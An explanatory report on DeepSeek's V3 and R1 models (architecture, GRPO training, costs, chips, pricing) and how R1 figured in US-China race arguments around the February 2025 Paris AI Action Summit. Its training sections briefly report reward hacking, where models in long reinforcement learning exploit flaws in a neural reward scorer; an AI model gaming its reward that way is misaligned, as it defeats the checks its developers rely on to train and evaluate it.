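# DeepSeek's January 2025 releases and the AI race argument at the Paris summit

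## What did DeepSeek release, and what was planned for Paris?

DeepSeek is a Chinese company that develops large language models, the kind of artificial intelligence (AI) behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a model that anyone could download and adapt. The company said R1 matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and programming. Three weeks later, on 10 and 11 February, political leaders, executives and researchers from more than 100 countries met in Paris for the AI Action Summit, the third in a series of international meetings on AI. Technology shares had fallen sharply on 27 January, and by the time of the summit politicians and executives were citing R1 in arguments about whether the United States was losing its lead to China and whether regulation would weaken its position further.

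### DeepSeek and its models

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in Hangzhou, China, in July 2023. It grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund he had co-founded in 2015, which owned and financed the new company. Venture capital investors had been reluctant to invest because they saw little chance of a quick return. High-Flyer also had hardware, because by 2021 Liang was buying processors in bulk from the American chipmaker Nvidia. He reportedly obtained 10,000 of its A100 chips before US export controls limited the sale of advanced AI chips to China and some other countries. Training a large model takes thousands of such chips for weeks, so a strong Chinese model was bound to raise the question of whether the controls worked.

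R1 was the last of three releases within a month. The first, on 26 December 2024, was V3, a general-purpose chat model that also served as the base for R1. DeepSeek (2024) reported that V3 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training and uses to produce its answers. V3 is a "mixture of experts", a network with many specialised parts. Each fragment of text passes through only a few of these parts, so only 37 billion parameters are active at a time, which saves computation. In the same announcement, DeepSeek welcomed "the gap between open and closed models narrowing", where open models are those anyone can download and closed models are those companies keep on their own servers. A month later, politicians argued about a different gap, between the best American and the best Chinese models, which is usually given in months or in points on a benchmark, a standard test.

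DeepSeek (2025) announced its chatbot app next, on 15 January, describing it as free, without advertisements, and powered by V3. R1 did not come out until 20 January, although some later accounts say the app ran on it from the start. By 27 January the app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store.

R1 is a reasoning model, a language model trained to write out many intermediate steps before it answers. In those steps it can try an approach, check it and start again, whereas an ordinary chat model begins its reply at once and often carries an early mistake through to the end. Writing out the steps takes extra computing time on every question, and it helps mostly in mathematics, programming and other tasks where an answer is clearly right or wrong.

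DeepSeek had already shown an early version of R1 in November 2024. According to *Reasoning Revealed*, an article from the online-teaching company DeepLearning.AI, this preview performed about as well as OpenAI's o1-preview on several mathematics and problem-solving benchmarks and, unlike o1, displayed its reasoning steps. Anyone could try it on the web, up to 50 messages a day. DeepSeek had also promised to release R1 openly, so specialists could expect R1 two months before the stock market reacted to it.

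DeepSeek (2025) announced R1 on 20 January, calling it "on par with OpenAI-o1" and fully open-source. "Open-weight" is more exact, because DeepSeek published the model's trained parameters, or weights, but did not release its training data under an open licence. Anyone with the hardware could run and adapt R1, but outsiders could not simply rebuild it from the same materials. The weights came under the MIT License, a permissive software licence that allows commercial use.

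DeepSeek also explicitly permitted distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Alongside R1 it published six smaller models distilled from R1, and it rated the two largest as equal to o1-mini, OpenAI's smaller reasoning model. Developers who preferred not to run the models themselves could pay DeepSeek $0.55 per million tokens (fragments of words) of new input and $2.19 per million tokens of output. The figure that drew the most attention, a training cost of under $6 million, was for V3.

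On 30 January, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to block its chatbot in Italy. But no authority could recall the model weights, because people around the world had already copied them.

### From Bletchley Park to Paris

The British government held the first summit of the series, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. It was limited to 100 people from 30 countries, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The summit focused on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the harm that could follow if people misused them or lost control of them. Twenty-eight countries, including France, signed the Bletchley Declaration on these risks. The summit also led to an international scientific report on AI safety.

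At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to write safety frameworks for their models. Governments agreed to identify the thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would become severe, and they hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris meeting, as the newsletter Transformer reported in *Leaked*. Safety was still central in Seoul, but the summit's name no longer included the word, and the hosts had added innovation and inclusion to the agenda.

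Anne Bouverot, President Emmanuel Macron's special envoy for AI, explained France's plan for the Paris summit to the Washington AI Network Podcast (2024) on 19 July 2024, six months before R1. She said safety "has a tendency to focus on the risks" and so holds people back. The summit's name included the word "action", she said, because the public would want to see concrete results after two summits. She did not want further voluntary commitments from companies, though the summit would take stock of the existing ones. Her main goal was "public interest AI", meaning help with computing power, data and training for countries without their own AI industry.

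In *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI*, published by the Carnegie Endowment five days after the interview appeared, Pouget (2024) judged that France had given frontier risks lower priority in favour of openness and innovation. He thought the French vision was at least partly designed to oppose the American and British habit of treating AI as a security matter. Tech Policy Press' *From Safety to Action* reported before the summit that the new name had also caused concern among people working on AI safety.

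The Paris summit's programme had five themes: public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Safety came under trust. *France Hosts Third International AI Summit*, by the law firm Akin Gump, summarises the aim there as building on a scientific consensus about safety and security. The French Foreign Ministry set out the programme in *AI Action Summit* (2025), a web page first published on 22 January, two days after R1's release, but preparatory working groups involving more than 800 people had met regularly since the summer of 2024.

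India co-chaired the summit. A scientific conference on 6 and 7 February and a cultural weekend preceded a forum for companies, researchers and civil society on the 10th and the leaders' session on the 11th. In December the organisers had hoped to bring together more than 95 heads of state, according to White House Correspondents Insider's *Anne Bouverot Interview* (2024). According to CSIS, several dozen heads of state attended, among more than 1,000 participants. The final declaration, in the copy issued by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), opens "Participants from over 100 countries".

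### The order of events

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 July 2024 | Bouverot explains the name "AI Action Summit" and its planned themes |
| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek shows a preview of R1 |
| 13 December 2024 | First press report of a draft closing statement for Paris |
| 26 December 2024 | DeepSeek releases V3 |
| 15 January 2025 | DeepSeek announces its chatbot app |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1; Donald Trump takes office and revokes Joe Biden's executive order on AI |
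| 21 January 2025 | OpenAI announces Stargate |
| 23 January 2025 | Trump signs his own executive order on AI |
| 27 January 2025 | Technology shares fall; Nvidia loses about 17% |
| 29 January 2025 | Publication of the International AI Safety Report |
| 30 January 2025 | Date on the draft declaration that later leaked |
| 4 February 2025 | Press report of further cuts to the summit's drafts |
| 7 February 2025 | The Council of the European Union circulates the declaration to its delegations |
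| 10–11 February 2025 | The summit meets; the United States and Britain do not sign the declaration |

Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, contained provisions for developers to share information about the safety of their models with the government, and it told agencies to study the risks. Trump revoked it in January 2025, within hours of taking office. It was one of 78 orders and memoranda on his list, which covered subjects from immigration to climate and was reprinted by the White House in *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). DeepSeek released R1 the same day, so the release can hardly have caused the revocation. Trump's team had also signalled the repeal during the transition, over concerns that the order stifled innovation, according to The Conference Board's *Rescinding AI Safety Executive Order*.

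Stargate followed on 21 January. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) described it as a new company that intended to invest $500 billion over four years in computing infrastructure for OpenAI in the United States, starting with $100 billion immediately. Two days later Trump signed the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), which replaced Biden's policy. Its stated aim was for the United States to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", and it gave officials 180 days to write an action plan for doing so. The market fall that made DeepSeek front-page news came four days after the order.

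The declaration's history is harder to date because outsiders know the drafts mainly through leaks. Hersey (2024), in *Global AI governance consensus could be established by French summit*, reported for the regulatory news service MLex that a draft closing statement described a future international consensus on AI governance and a new global forum to go with it. That draft certainly predates both V3 and R1. The text that Transformer published in the week before the summit is dated 30 January, ten days after R1 and three days after the market fall. On 4 February, Hersey (2025), in *Expectations for Paris AI summit agreement further reduced, draft documents show*, described drafts with lower ambitions on human rights, jobs, the environment and global governance. Three days later, the Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*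 (2025) gave delegations the text for adoption, with the number of participating countries still blank.

The International AI Safety Report, which began at the Bletchley summit, appeared on 29 January, after the market fall and before the Paris summit. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, coordinated the scientific report, which had more than 100 contributors. He spoke at many of the side events in Paris, while the leaders played safety down in their speeches.

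China and France signed the declaration on sustainable, inclusive AI. On the afternoon of 11 February, MLex's *Global 'sustainable, inclusive AI' declaration signed by China* (2025) counted 58 countries as signatories, plus the European Union and the African Union. CSIS later put the total at 61 countries and regional blocs.

Some decisions were made before R1's release on 20 January, so R1 cannot have caused them, but it may have influenced later ones. The release may have changed a government's position or only given it an example to support a position it already held. Telling which happened requires checking whether the government's position moved after 20 January, whether it gave R1 as its reason, whether its texts or decisions changed, and whether something else, such as the new administration in Washington, explains the change better.

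## How was the model built, and how little did it cost?

DeepSeek made R1 in two stages. It first trained V3's base model to predict text, which took just under two months and accounts for almost all of the widely reported $6 million cost. It then trained that base model to reason, which took less than two weeks on a quarter as many chips. Both stages used Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 chip that Nvidia made for China to comply with American export controls. The H800 computes as fast as the H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly, according to *DeepSeek Debates*, an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025).

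### What saved money in V3

V3 passes each token through 61 layers. In every layer, an attention step relates the token to the text before it, and a feed-forward network then processes the token on its own. A conventional, or dense, model uses the whole feed-forward network for every token. V3 instead uses a mixture of experts. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes how DeepSeek divided the network into 257 parts, called experts, in all but the first three layers. One expert processes every token. The model scores how well each of the other 256 suits the token, sends the token to the eight with the highest scores, and adds up their outputs in proportion to those scores.

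About 653 billion of V3's 671 billion parameters are in the experts that the model selects from, according to Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1*, which is why so few parameters are active at a time. In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, Zhao, Deng and other DeepSeek engineers (2025) estimated that training took about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model with fewer total parameters.

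The saving shrinks if the model keeps using the same few experts, because the chips that hold the others sit idle. Developers usually prevent this by adding a penalty for uneven use to the training objective, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert an adjustable bonus that affects only the choice of experts. Each training step lowers the bonus for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones. In DeepSeek's comparison on a model of 229 billion parameters, replacing the usual penalty with this bonus raised the score on a programming test from 40.2 to 46.3 but lowered the score on a general knowledge test from 68.3 to 67.2.

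Spreading the experts over many chips also requires sending tokens between the chips, which the H800 does slowly. Without countermeasures, DeepSeek's chips would have spent about as much time communicating as computing. Its engineers wrote a schedule that lets a chip compute on one batch while the data for another is in transit. They also confined each token to at most four eight-chip servers and set aside 20 of each H800's 132 processing units for moving data. Even so, Epoch AI estimated that the chips reached only about 23% of their theoretical speed.

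V3 also saves memory. To write the next token, a language model needs two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token in the conversation. Storing them avoids recomputing them, but in a long conversation they take up a lot of the chip's memory. V3 compresses them using a technique DeepSeek calls multi-head latent attention. In each layer it stores 512 numbers from which it can reconstruct the keys and values, plus 64 that carry the token's position. With 61 layers and two bytes per number, that makes 576 × 61 × 2 = 70,272 bytes per token, or about 70 kilobytes. Llama 3.1 405B needs 516 kilobytes per token, according to Zhao and colleagues. The compression means V3 has to do more arithmetic when it writes its answers. It saves memory mainly when people use the model, so it matters more for the price of an answer than for the $6 million.

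DeepSeek also did most of V3's arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which halves the memory they take up and in theory doubles the speed. Eight bits cover only a narrow range of values, so scaling all the numbers in a calculation to fit an unusually large one can round the small ones to zero. DeepSeek scaled the numbers in small groups, so that an outlier affected only its own group. The H800 keeps only about 14 bits when it adds up 8-bit products, so DeepSeek also moved running sums into a more precise format at short intervals. Sensitive parts of the model, including attention, stayed at higher precision. In trials on two smaller models, each trained on about a trillion tokens, the training error stayed within 0.25% of that of a 16-bit run.

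Little of this was new in January 2025. The compressed attention came from V2, which DeepSeek released in May 2024. Patel and colleagues wrote that leading American companies had been training in 8-bit precision for some time. R1 has the same architecture as V3, so specialists who read the V3 report in December already knew most of what made R1 cheap to run.

### How DeepSeek trained R1 to reason

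*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how work on R1 began with an experimental model, R1-Zero, which was built from V3's base model using only reinforcement learning. In this method, a model makes many attempts, receives a score for each, and adjusts its parameters so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. The researchers gave it no worked solutions to imitate. The problems came from mathematics, programming and logic, where a program can check the answer by comparing the final number with the correct one or running the code against a set of tests. The model earned one reward for a correct answer and another for setting out its reasoning in a separate section before the answer. The researchers did not use a second neural network to score the answers, because a model in long training tends to find and exploit that network's mistakes, which is known as reward hacking.

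They turned rewards into changes to the model with a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). At each training step the model answered 32 problems 16 times each. A reward means little by itself, since a right answer to an easy problem is no great achievement, so GRPO compares each answer with the other answers to the same problem. In a group of G answers, the advantage of answer i is

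A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

where r_i is the answer's reward and std is the standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards typically lie from their mean.

If only one of four answers is right, and it gets a reward of 1 while the others get 0, the mean reward is 0.25. The squared distances from the mean are 0.5625 for the right answer and 0.0625 for each wrong one. Their average is 0.1875, so the standard deviation is √0.1875 = 0.433. The right answer therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong answer has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. Training then makes the tokens of the right answer more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely, by amounts that depend on these advantages. If three of the four answers were right, each right one would have an advantage of only 0.58, so a right answer counts for more on a hard problem. If all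 four are right or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem.

GRPO also limits how much a single training step can change the model. It caps the credit for making an answer more likely, and it subtracts a small penalty when the model differs from a reference copy of itself. The researchers replaced that copy with the latest version every 400 steps.

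The standard alternative, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), costs more because it needs a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to predict the reward an unfinished answer will earn. GRPO uses the group's mean reward instead. DeepSeek compared the two methods on a small model in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the version of the R1 paper that *Nature* published in September. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with its usual settings but nearly as well after careful tuning, so GRPO's main benefit was its lower cost.

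During training, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers became longer, and it increasingly checked its own work and tried other approaches. Guo and colleagues described an "aha moment" when the model suddenly began using the word "wait" often in its reasoning, which they took as a sign that it was developing strategies by itself.

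DeepSeek's own account gives some reason for caution about that. The word became common only after step 8,000 of 10,400, and at step 8,200 the researchers doubled the maximum answer length, which left the model more room to reconsider. V3's training text had also contained a great deal of mathematics and code, so the base model had learned from plenty of worked reasoning before reinforcement learning began. Still, R1-Zero was good evidence that a strong base model can improve greatly at reasoning without people writing out solutions, which is slow and expensive work.

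R1-Zero was awkward to use, however. It mixed English and Chinese in the same answer, its reasoning was hard to read, and it was weak at general writing. DeepSeek went back to V3's base model and trained R1 in further stages. Guo and colleagues reported scores for each intermediate version:

| Version | What DeepSeek did | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | IF-Eval (following instructions) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) |
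|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| R1-Dev1 | Fine-tuning on thousands of readable examples | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| R1-Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| R1-Dev3 | Fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning and general requests | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

The readable examples made the model much better at following instructions but lowered its AIME score by 19 points. Reinforcement learning recovered most of that loss. In this stage, DeepSeek also rewarded the model for keeping to one language, although this slightly lowered its performance in tests. Of the 800,000 examples for R1-Dev3, about 600,000 were reasoning examples that DeepSeek selected from the model's own output, and about 200,000 covered other tasks.

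A program can't check writing or conversation for a correct answer, so in the last stage DeepSeek did use neural networks to score helpfulness and safety. It used them only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps because longer use led to reward hacking. R1 scored only two points higher than R1-Zero on AIME, but it was far better at ordinary requests.

DeepSeek used the same 800,000 examples to fine-tune the six smaller models it published with R1, and did not need to train them with reinforcement learning. Epoch AI considered such results a likely reason why companies such as OpenAI keep their models' reasoning secret, since a limited number of examples is enough to turn another base model into a competent reasoner.

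### What the final training runs cost

DeepSeek published the chip-hours for V3 in December 2024 and those for R1 in September 2025. It converted both into dollars by assuming that an H800 rents for $2 an hour.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: main training on text | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: final tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
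| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: making the fine-tuning examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: training | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

The first three rows add up to 2.788 million hours and $5.576 million, the figure that became famous. R1's own training adds $294,000. These sums are what the same hours would have cost a company renting the chips. DeepSeek did not pay them, because it trained V3 on its own cluster. At $3 an hour instead of $2, the total including R1 would be $8.8 million.

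Many people suspected that DeepSeek had understated the cost of V3. Epoch AI checked the figure against the model's size. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token. With V3's 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, that is about 3 × 10^24 operations. A cluster of 2,048 H800s can do that in 55 days at the 23% of theoretical speed mentioned above. Epoch AI considered that speed unspectacular and the reported cost, if anything, high for a model of this design. Llama 3 70B had taken about twice as much computation and did worse on benchmarks, which Epoch AI attributed to V3's better architecture and perhaps better data.

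Before DeepSeek published a figure for R1's own training, Epoch AI estimated the cost at about $1 million, more than three times what the company later disclosed. Epoch AI assumed that each training step used 1,024 problems with 64 answers each, but DeepSeek had used 32 problems with 16 answers each. Epoch AI had warned that these numbers were the largest source of uncertainty in its estimate.

Patel and colleagues suspected that DeepSeek had left the amount of computation out of the January paper because it would have revealed more chips than the company had suggested. The figures in *Nature* do not support this, at least for the final runs. According to DeepSeek, R1-Zero took about 198 hours on 512 chips, and R1 took about 80 hours on the same chips.

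### What the $5.6 million leaves out

DeepSeek stated in *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* that the figure excludes earlier research and trial runs to test architectures, algorithms and data. It also excludes failed experiments, salaries and chip purchases. Patel and colleagues put DeepSeek's staff at about 150 and mentioned reports of pay offers above $1.3 million for promising candidates. They wrote that work on the compressed attention alone had taken a team several months.

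R1's $294,000 figure is just as narrow. Its cost table counts only H800 hours, which leaves out DeepSeek's earlier tests of its methods on a 30-billion-parameter model using older A100 chips. DeepSeek also used reasoning examples from an early R1-series model in V3's final tuning, but V3's cost table has no entry for training that model.

OpenAI may have unintentionally borne part of the cost. DeepSeek acknowledged in the *Nature* supplement that some web pages in V3's training text contained many answers from OpenAI's models, and that V3 may have learned from them. It said it had not deliberately included such text in the last phase of the main training. Patel and colleagues believed that part of DeepSeek's data came from OpenAI's models. Neither they nor DeepSeek estimated how much this had helped.

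American companies also spend far more on the whole effort than on a final training run. Patel and colleagues put the cost of training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from the American company Anthropic, at tens of millions of dollars, while Anthropic was raising billions from investors. The $5.6 million should therefore be compared with tens of millions. That is still a large saving, though Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that it was about what one would expect given the falling cost of training.

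### How many chips DeepSeek had

DeepSeek and High-Flyer have documented two clusters, one of 2,048 H800s that trained V3 and one of 10,000 A100s that belongs to High-Flyer. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024), published five months before R1, describes the A100 cluster. Its builders reported that their design had halved the construction cost and reached 80% of the performance of Nvidia's own A100 system on less than 60% of the power.

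On 31 January 2025, four days after technology shares fell, Patel and colleagues published much larger estimates. They believed that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, a generation that includes the H100, H800 and H20. They put the H800s and H100s at about 10,000 each. The remaining 30,000 or so were presumably H20s, the only one of the three that Nvidia could still sell to Chinese companies. For the H20s, they referred to orders. They estimated that the servers cost about $1.6 billion in total and that operating them cost another $944 million. They were more confident that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history.

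The evidence they mentioned was indirect. High-Flyer had been buying chips since before the export controls, Nvidia had produced more than a million H20s in nine months, and DeepSeek had promised job applicants the use of tens of thousands of chips. The figure of 50,000 is therefore an informed estimate from early 2025 rather than a count. High-Flyer shares the chips and uses some of them for trading, so DeepSeek did not have all of them for building models. But the documented clusters alone come to about 12,000 chips, six times as many as V3's final run needed, which shows that DeepSeek was not a low-budget operation.

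Journalists soon treated these figures as contradictory. TechSpot's *DeepSeek AI costs far exceed $5.5 million claim* took the $5.576 million to be the cost of R1, said the claim had cut Nvidia's value by $600 billion in a day, and reported "true costs" of $1.6 billion. The two figures can both be right because they cover different things. DeepSeek's $5.576 million is the rental value of one training run, for V3, while SemiAnalysis's $1.6 billion is an estimate for servers that DeepSeek and High-Flyer use for research, work on many models, trading and answering users.

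In September, some coverage instead understated the cost. The figure in CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* covers only the step from V3's base model to R1. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* explained that this was in addition to about $6 million for the base model.

### What users paid

The price of using R1 was a separate matter again, and here the difference from OpenAI's o1 was very large. Developers paid DeepSeek and OpenAI, on its page for *o1*, the following amounts per million tokens:

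| | R1 | o1 | o1 price as a multiple of R1's |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | $0.55 | $15.00 | 27 |
| Repeated input still in the cache | $0.14 | $7.50 | 54 |
| Output | $2.19 | $60.00 | 27 |

VentureBeat's *Open-source DeepSeek-R1 uses pure reinforcement learning to match OpenAI o1* gave the same prices for new input and output when R1 came out. A request with 1,000 tokens of new input and 10,000 tokens of output would have cost about 62 cents with o1 and just over 2 cents with R1.

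Epoch AI attributed most of the 27-fold price gap to OpenAI's large profit margins, with DeepSeek selling at close to its running costs, though it could not rule out that R1 was also somewhat more efficient. The gap therefore does not show that R1 was 27 times cheaper to run, let alone to train. Patel and colleagues also thought that DeepSeek was making no money on R1 and wanted market share. They pointed out that Google had released a reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a month before R1 and charged considerably less for it, though it attracted far less attention.

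Users could also avoid DeepSeek's charges by running the published weights themselves. Zhao and colleagues reported that the complete V3 model runs at nearly 20 tokens per second on a server costing about $10,000, with a consumer graphics card. R1 is the same size, but it writes out its reasoning before answering. At that speed, the user would wait about four minutes for an answer to a problem that takes 5,000 tokens of reasoning.

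## Did it show that China was closing the gap?

R1 showed that a Chinese company could match OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and programming within months, but not that Chinese companies had as much computing power as their American rivals or matched them in other abilities. Most measurements since then have put the best Chinese models between four and eight months behind the best American ones, though the gap had narrowed somewhat by mid-2026.

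"The gap" can mean the difference in benchmark scores, the time it takes a Chinese model to match an earlier American one, the difference in computing power, or the difference in how widely people use the models. These can move in opposite directions. A company can catch up on benchmarks while falling further behind in computing power, and a cheap model can win users without being better.

### What R1 showed in January 2025

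On benchmarks, R1 was close to o1 but not equal to it everywhere. *DeepSeek-R1* compares it with OpenAI's version of o1 from 17 December 2024:

| Test | What it covers | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| MATH-500 | Mathematics problems | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| Codeforces (rating) | Programming contests | 2,029 | 2,061 |
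| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| Aider Polyglot | Editing code in several languages | 53.3 | 61.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | PhD-level science questions | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| MMLU | General knowledge | 90.8 | 91.8 |
| SimpleQA | Obscure facts | 30.1 | 47.0 |

R1 and OpenAI's model were level in mathematics and competitive programming, where a program can check the answers and where DeepSeek had concentrated its reinforcement learning. R1's small leads there mean little. It led by 0.6 points on the AIME test, which has 30 questions worth 3.3 points each. OpenAI's model was clearly better at editing code, answering science questions and, above all, recalling obscure facts.

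DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because o1 was hard to access from mainland China, so the two companies may have tested under different conditions. DeepSeek had filtered test questions out of its training text, but it acknowledged that paraphrased ones could have remained. Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two answers without knowing which models wrote them, provided an outside check. On 24 January, in its ranking adjusted for length and formatting, R1 shared first place with o1 and an experimental Google model.

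The delay depends on which American model R1 is compared with. R1 came out 130 days after OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, but only 34 days after the December version of o1. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, allows an estimate that doesn't rely on a single pair of models. Epoch AI scores o1-mini at 136.6, R1 at 139.3 and o1 at 142.7. If American progress was steady between September and December 2024, it passed R1's level in late October, about three months before R1 appeared. R1's score is uncertain by about two points either way, which moves that date by about a month.

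Measuring the gap by release dates also leaves out models that a company has built but not yet released. OpenAI had announced o3, the successor to o1, on 20 December, and it scored about 147 on the same index when it came out in April.

R1 did not show that China was catching up in computing power. Epoch AI estimated that R1 took 4 × 10^24 operations to train, about a fifth of what OpenAI had used for GPT-4 two years earlier. Grok 3, which the American company xAI introduced in February 2025, took nearly 90 times as much computation to train as R1 and scored slightly lower on the index, though the version Epoch AI scored did not write out reasoning steps before answering. R1 was therefore evidence that a company could reach a given score with much less computation.

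R1 attracted users immediately. A rush of new downloads took the app to first place in Apple's US store, though that ranking doesn't measure how many people would keep using it. Within two months, WeChat, Baidu and Huawei Cloud had built R1 into their services in China, according to *A "DeepSeek Moment"?* (Pajot, 2025), a memo for the French Institute of International Relations (IFRI). A US government agency reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models from model-sharing sites rose by nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025, but found that DeepSeek was still behind American companies in adoption.

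### How Sacks and Amodei estimated the delay

David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, gave the best-known estimate on 28 January, the day after technology shares fell. He said in an interview reported in Fox News' *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race* that the United States had "somewhere between a three and six month lead". He reasoned that R1 was comparable to o1, which had come out about four months earlier.

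That is one comparison between two models, in the field where DeepSeek was strongest. The four-month figure also starts from o1-preview in September, whereas DeepSeek had compared R1 with the better version from December. Sacks's range still fits the roughly three months that Epoch AI's scores imply for R1. It is less convincing as a general estimate of the gap between the two countries, because other kinds of models showed a longer delay.

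He repeated the range in June. PC Gamer's *Trump's AI czar echoes Jen-Hsun* reported that the White House then explained that he had meant models, and that it considered China years behind in chips. DeepSeek had updated R1 by then, but the new version still scored slightly below the December version of o1 on Epoch AI's index. That put DeepSeek about five months behind, near the upper end of his range.

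Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, published a more detailed estimate the day after Sacks's interview. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he considered V3 a greater innovation than R1. He judged that V3 performed nearly as well as American models 7 to 10 months older and cost a good deal less to train, though the savings were far smaller than people were suggesting.

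Amodei guessed that the cost of training a model to a given level falls about fourfold each year as methods and chips improve. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months before he wrote, so he expected an equally good model to cost a third or a quarter as much by then. He considered V3 weaker than Sonnet, by enough to halve the expected cost again, to about an eighth of Sonnet's. Eight times V3's reported $5.6 million is about $45 million, and Amodei put Sonnet's cost at a few tens of millions, so by these numbers V3 was at best on the trend.

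Outsiders cannot check all of Amodei's claims. The fourfold rate is a guess, he relied partly on Anthropic's internal tests, and his essay argued for stricter export controls. DeepSeek's own tests only partly support his description of Sonnet as "notably ahead". Sonnet beat V3 at fixing real software, by 50.8% to 42.0%, and at PhD-level science questions, by 65.0% to 59.1%, but V3 was far ahead in competition mathematics, by 39.2% to 16.0%.

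He explained R1 separately, saying that companies had only just begun to use reinforcement learning to train models to reason, and that at that stage spending $1 million instead of $100,000 was enough for large gains. Several companies could therefore build a good reasoning model from a strong base model. He called this a temporary "crossover point" and expected it to end quickly once companies were spending hundreds of millions of dollars on this kind of training. He did think it was new and geopolitically important that a Chinese company had been the first to demonstrate the expected fall in costs.

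Pajot, who had no company to defend, reached a similar view in March. He called DeepSeek's work a significant optimisation of existing technology and rejected the popular comparison with Sputnik, the Soviet satellite of 1957, because R1 was not a scientific breakthrough and had not endangered American leadership. He noted that hardly anyone had paid attention when American researchers built an open reasoning model for less than $50 soon after R1, and concluded that DeepSeek's nationality had caused more alarm than its methods. But he considered the rise of Chinese AI real, since Alibaba, ByteDance and Moonshot AI were developing strong models too.

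Pajot's two judgements are compatible, because a company can shorten the delay by reproducing others' advances quickly and cheaply, without inventing a new kind of model. Whether R1 was a breakthrough is a separate question from whether China was catching up, though commentators often treated an answer to one as an answer to both.

### What later measurements found

Most of the gap in benchmark scores between the best American and Chinese models had disappeared before R1 came out and drew public attention to the trend. The AI Index 2025, an annual report from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2025), compared the two countries' best models at the end of 2023 and the end of 2024. Over that year, the American lead fell from 17.5 to 0.3 percentage points on MMLU, from 24.3 to 1.6 on the mathematics test MATH, and from 31.6 to 3.7 on the programming test HumanEval, according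 to TrendFlows' summary.

However, these tests overstate how much the gap had narrowed. By the end of 2024, V3, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet all scored between 87% and 89% on MMLU. Once most good models answer nearly every question correctly, a test can no longer show which is better.

Votes on Chatbot Arena do not have this ceiling. The site uses a rating system adapted from chess, in which a model that leads another by d points is expected to win a share of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their comparisons. The best American model led the best Chinese one by 103 points in January 2024 and by 23 in February 2025, according to Voronoi's *Comparing U.S. vs. Chinese AI Model Performance*, which used the AI Index data. The American model's expected share of wins against the Chinese one therefore fell from 64% to 53%.

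By March 2026 the American lead had grown slightly to 39 points, which corresponds to a 56% win rate. The Next Web (2026) nevertheless reported that the gap had "collapsed to 2.7%". That percentage is the difference between the two ratings divided by the lower one, and it has no useful meaning because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. The same calculation gives a smaller gap, 1.7%, for February 2025.

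In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, compared three DeepSeek models, including R1, with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. One American model also cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance, so DeepSeek had lost the price advantage that made R1 famous, at least against that model.

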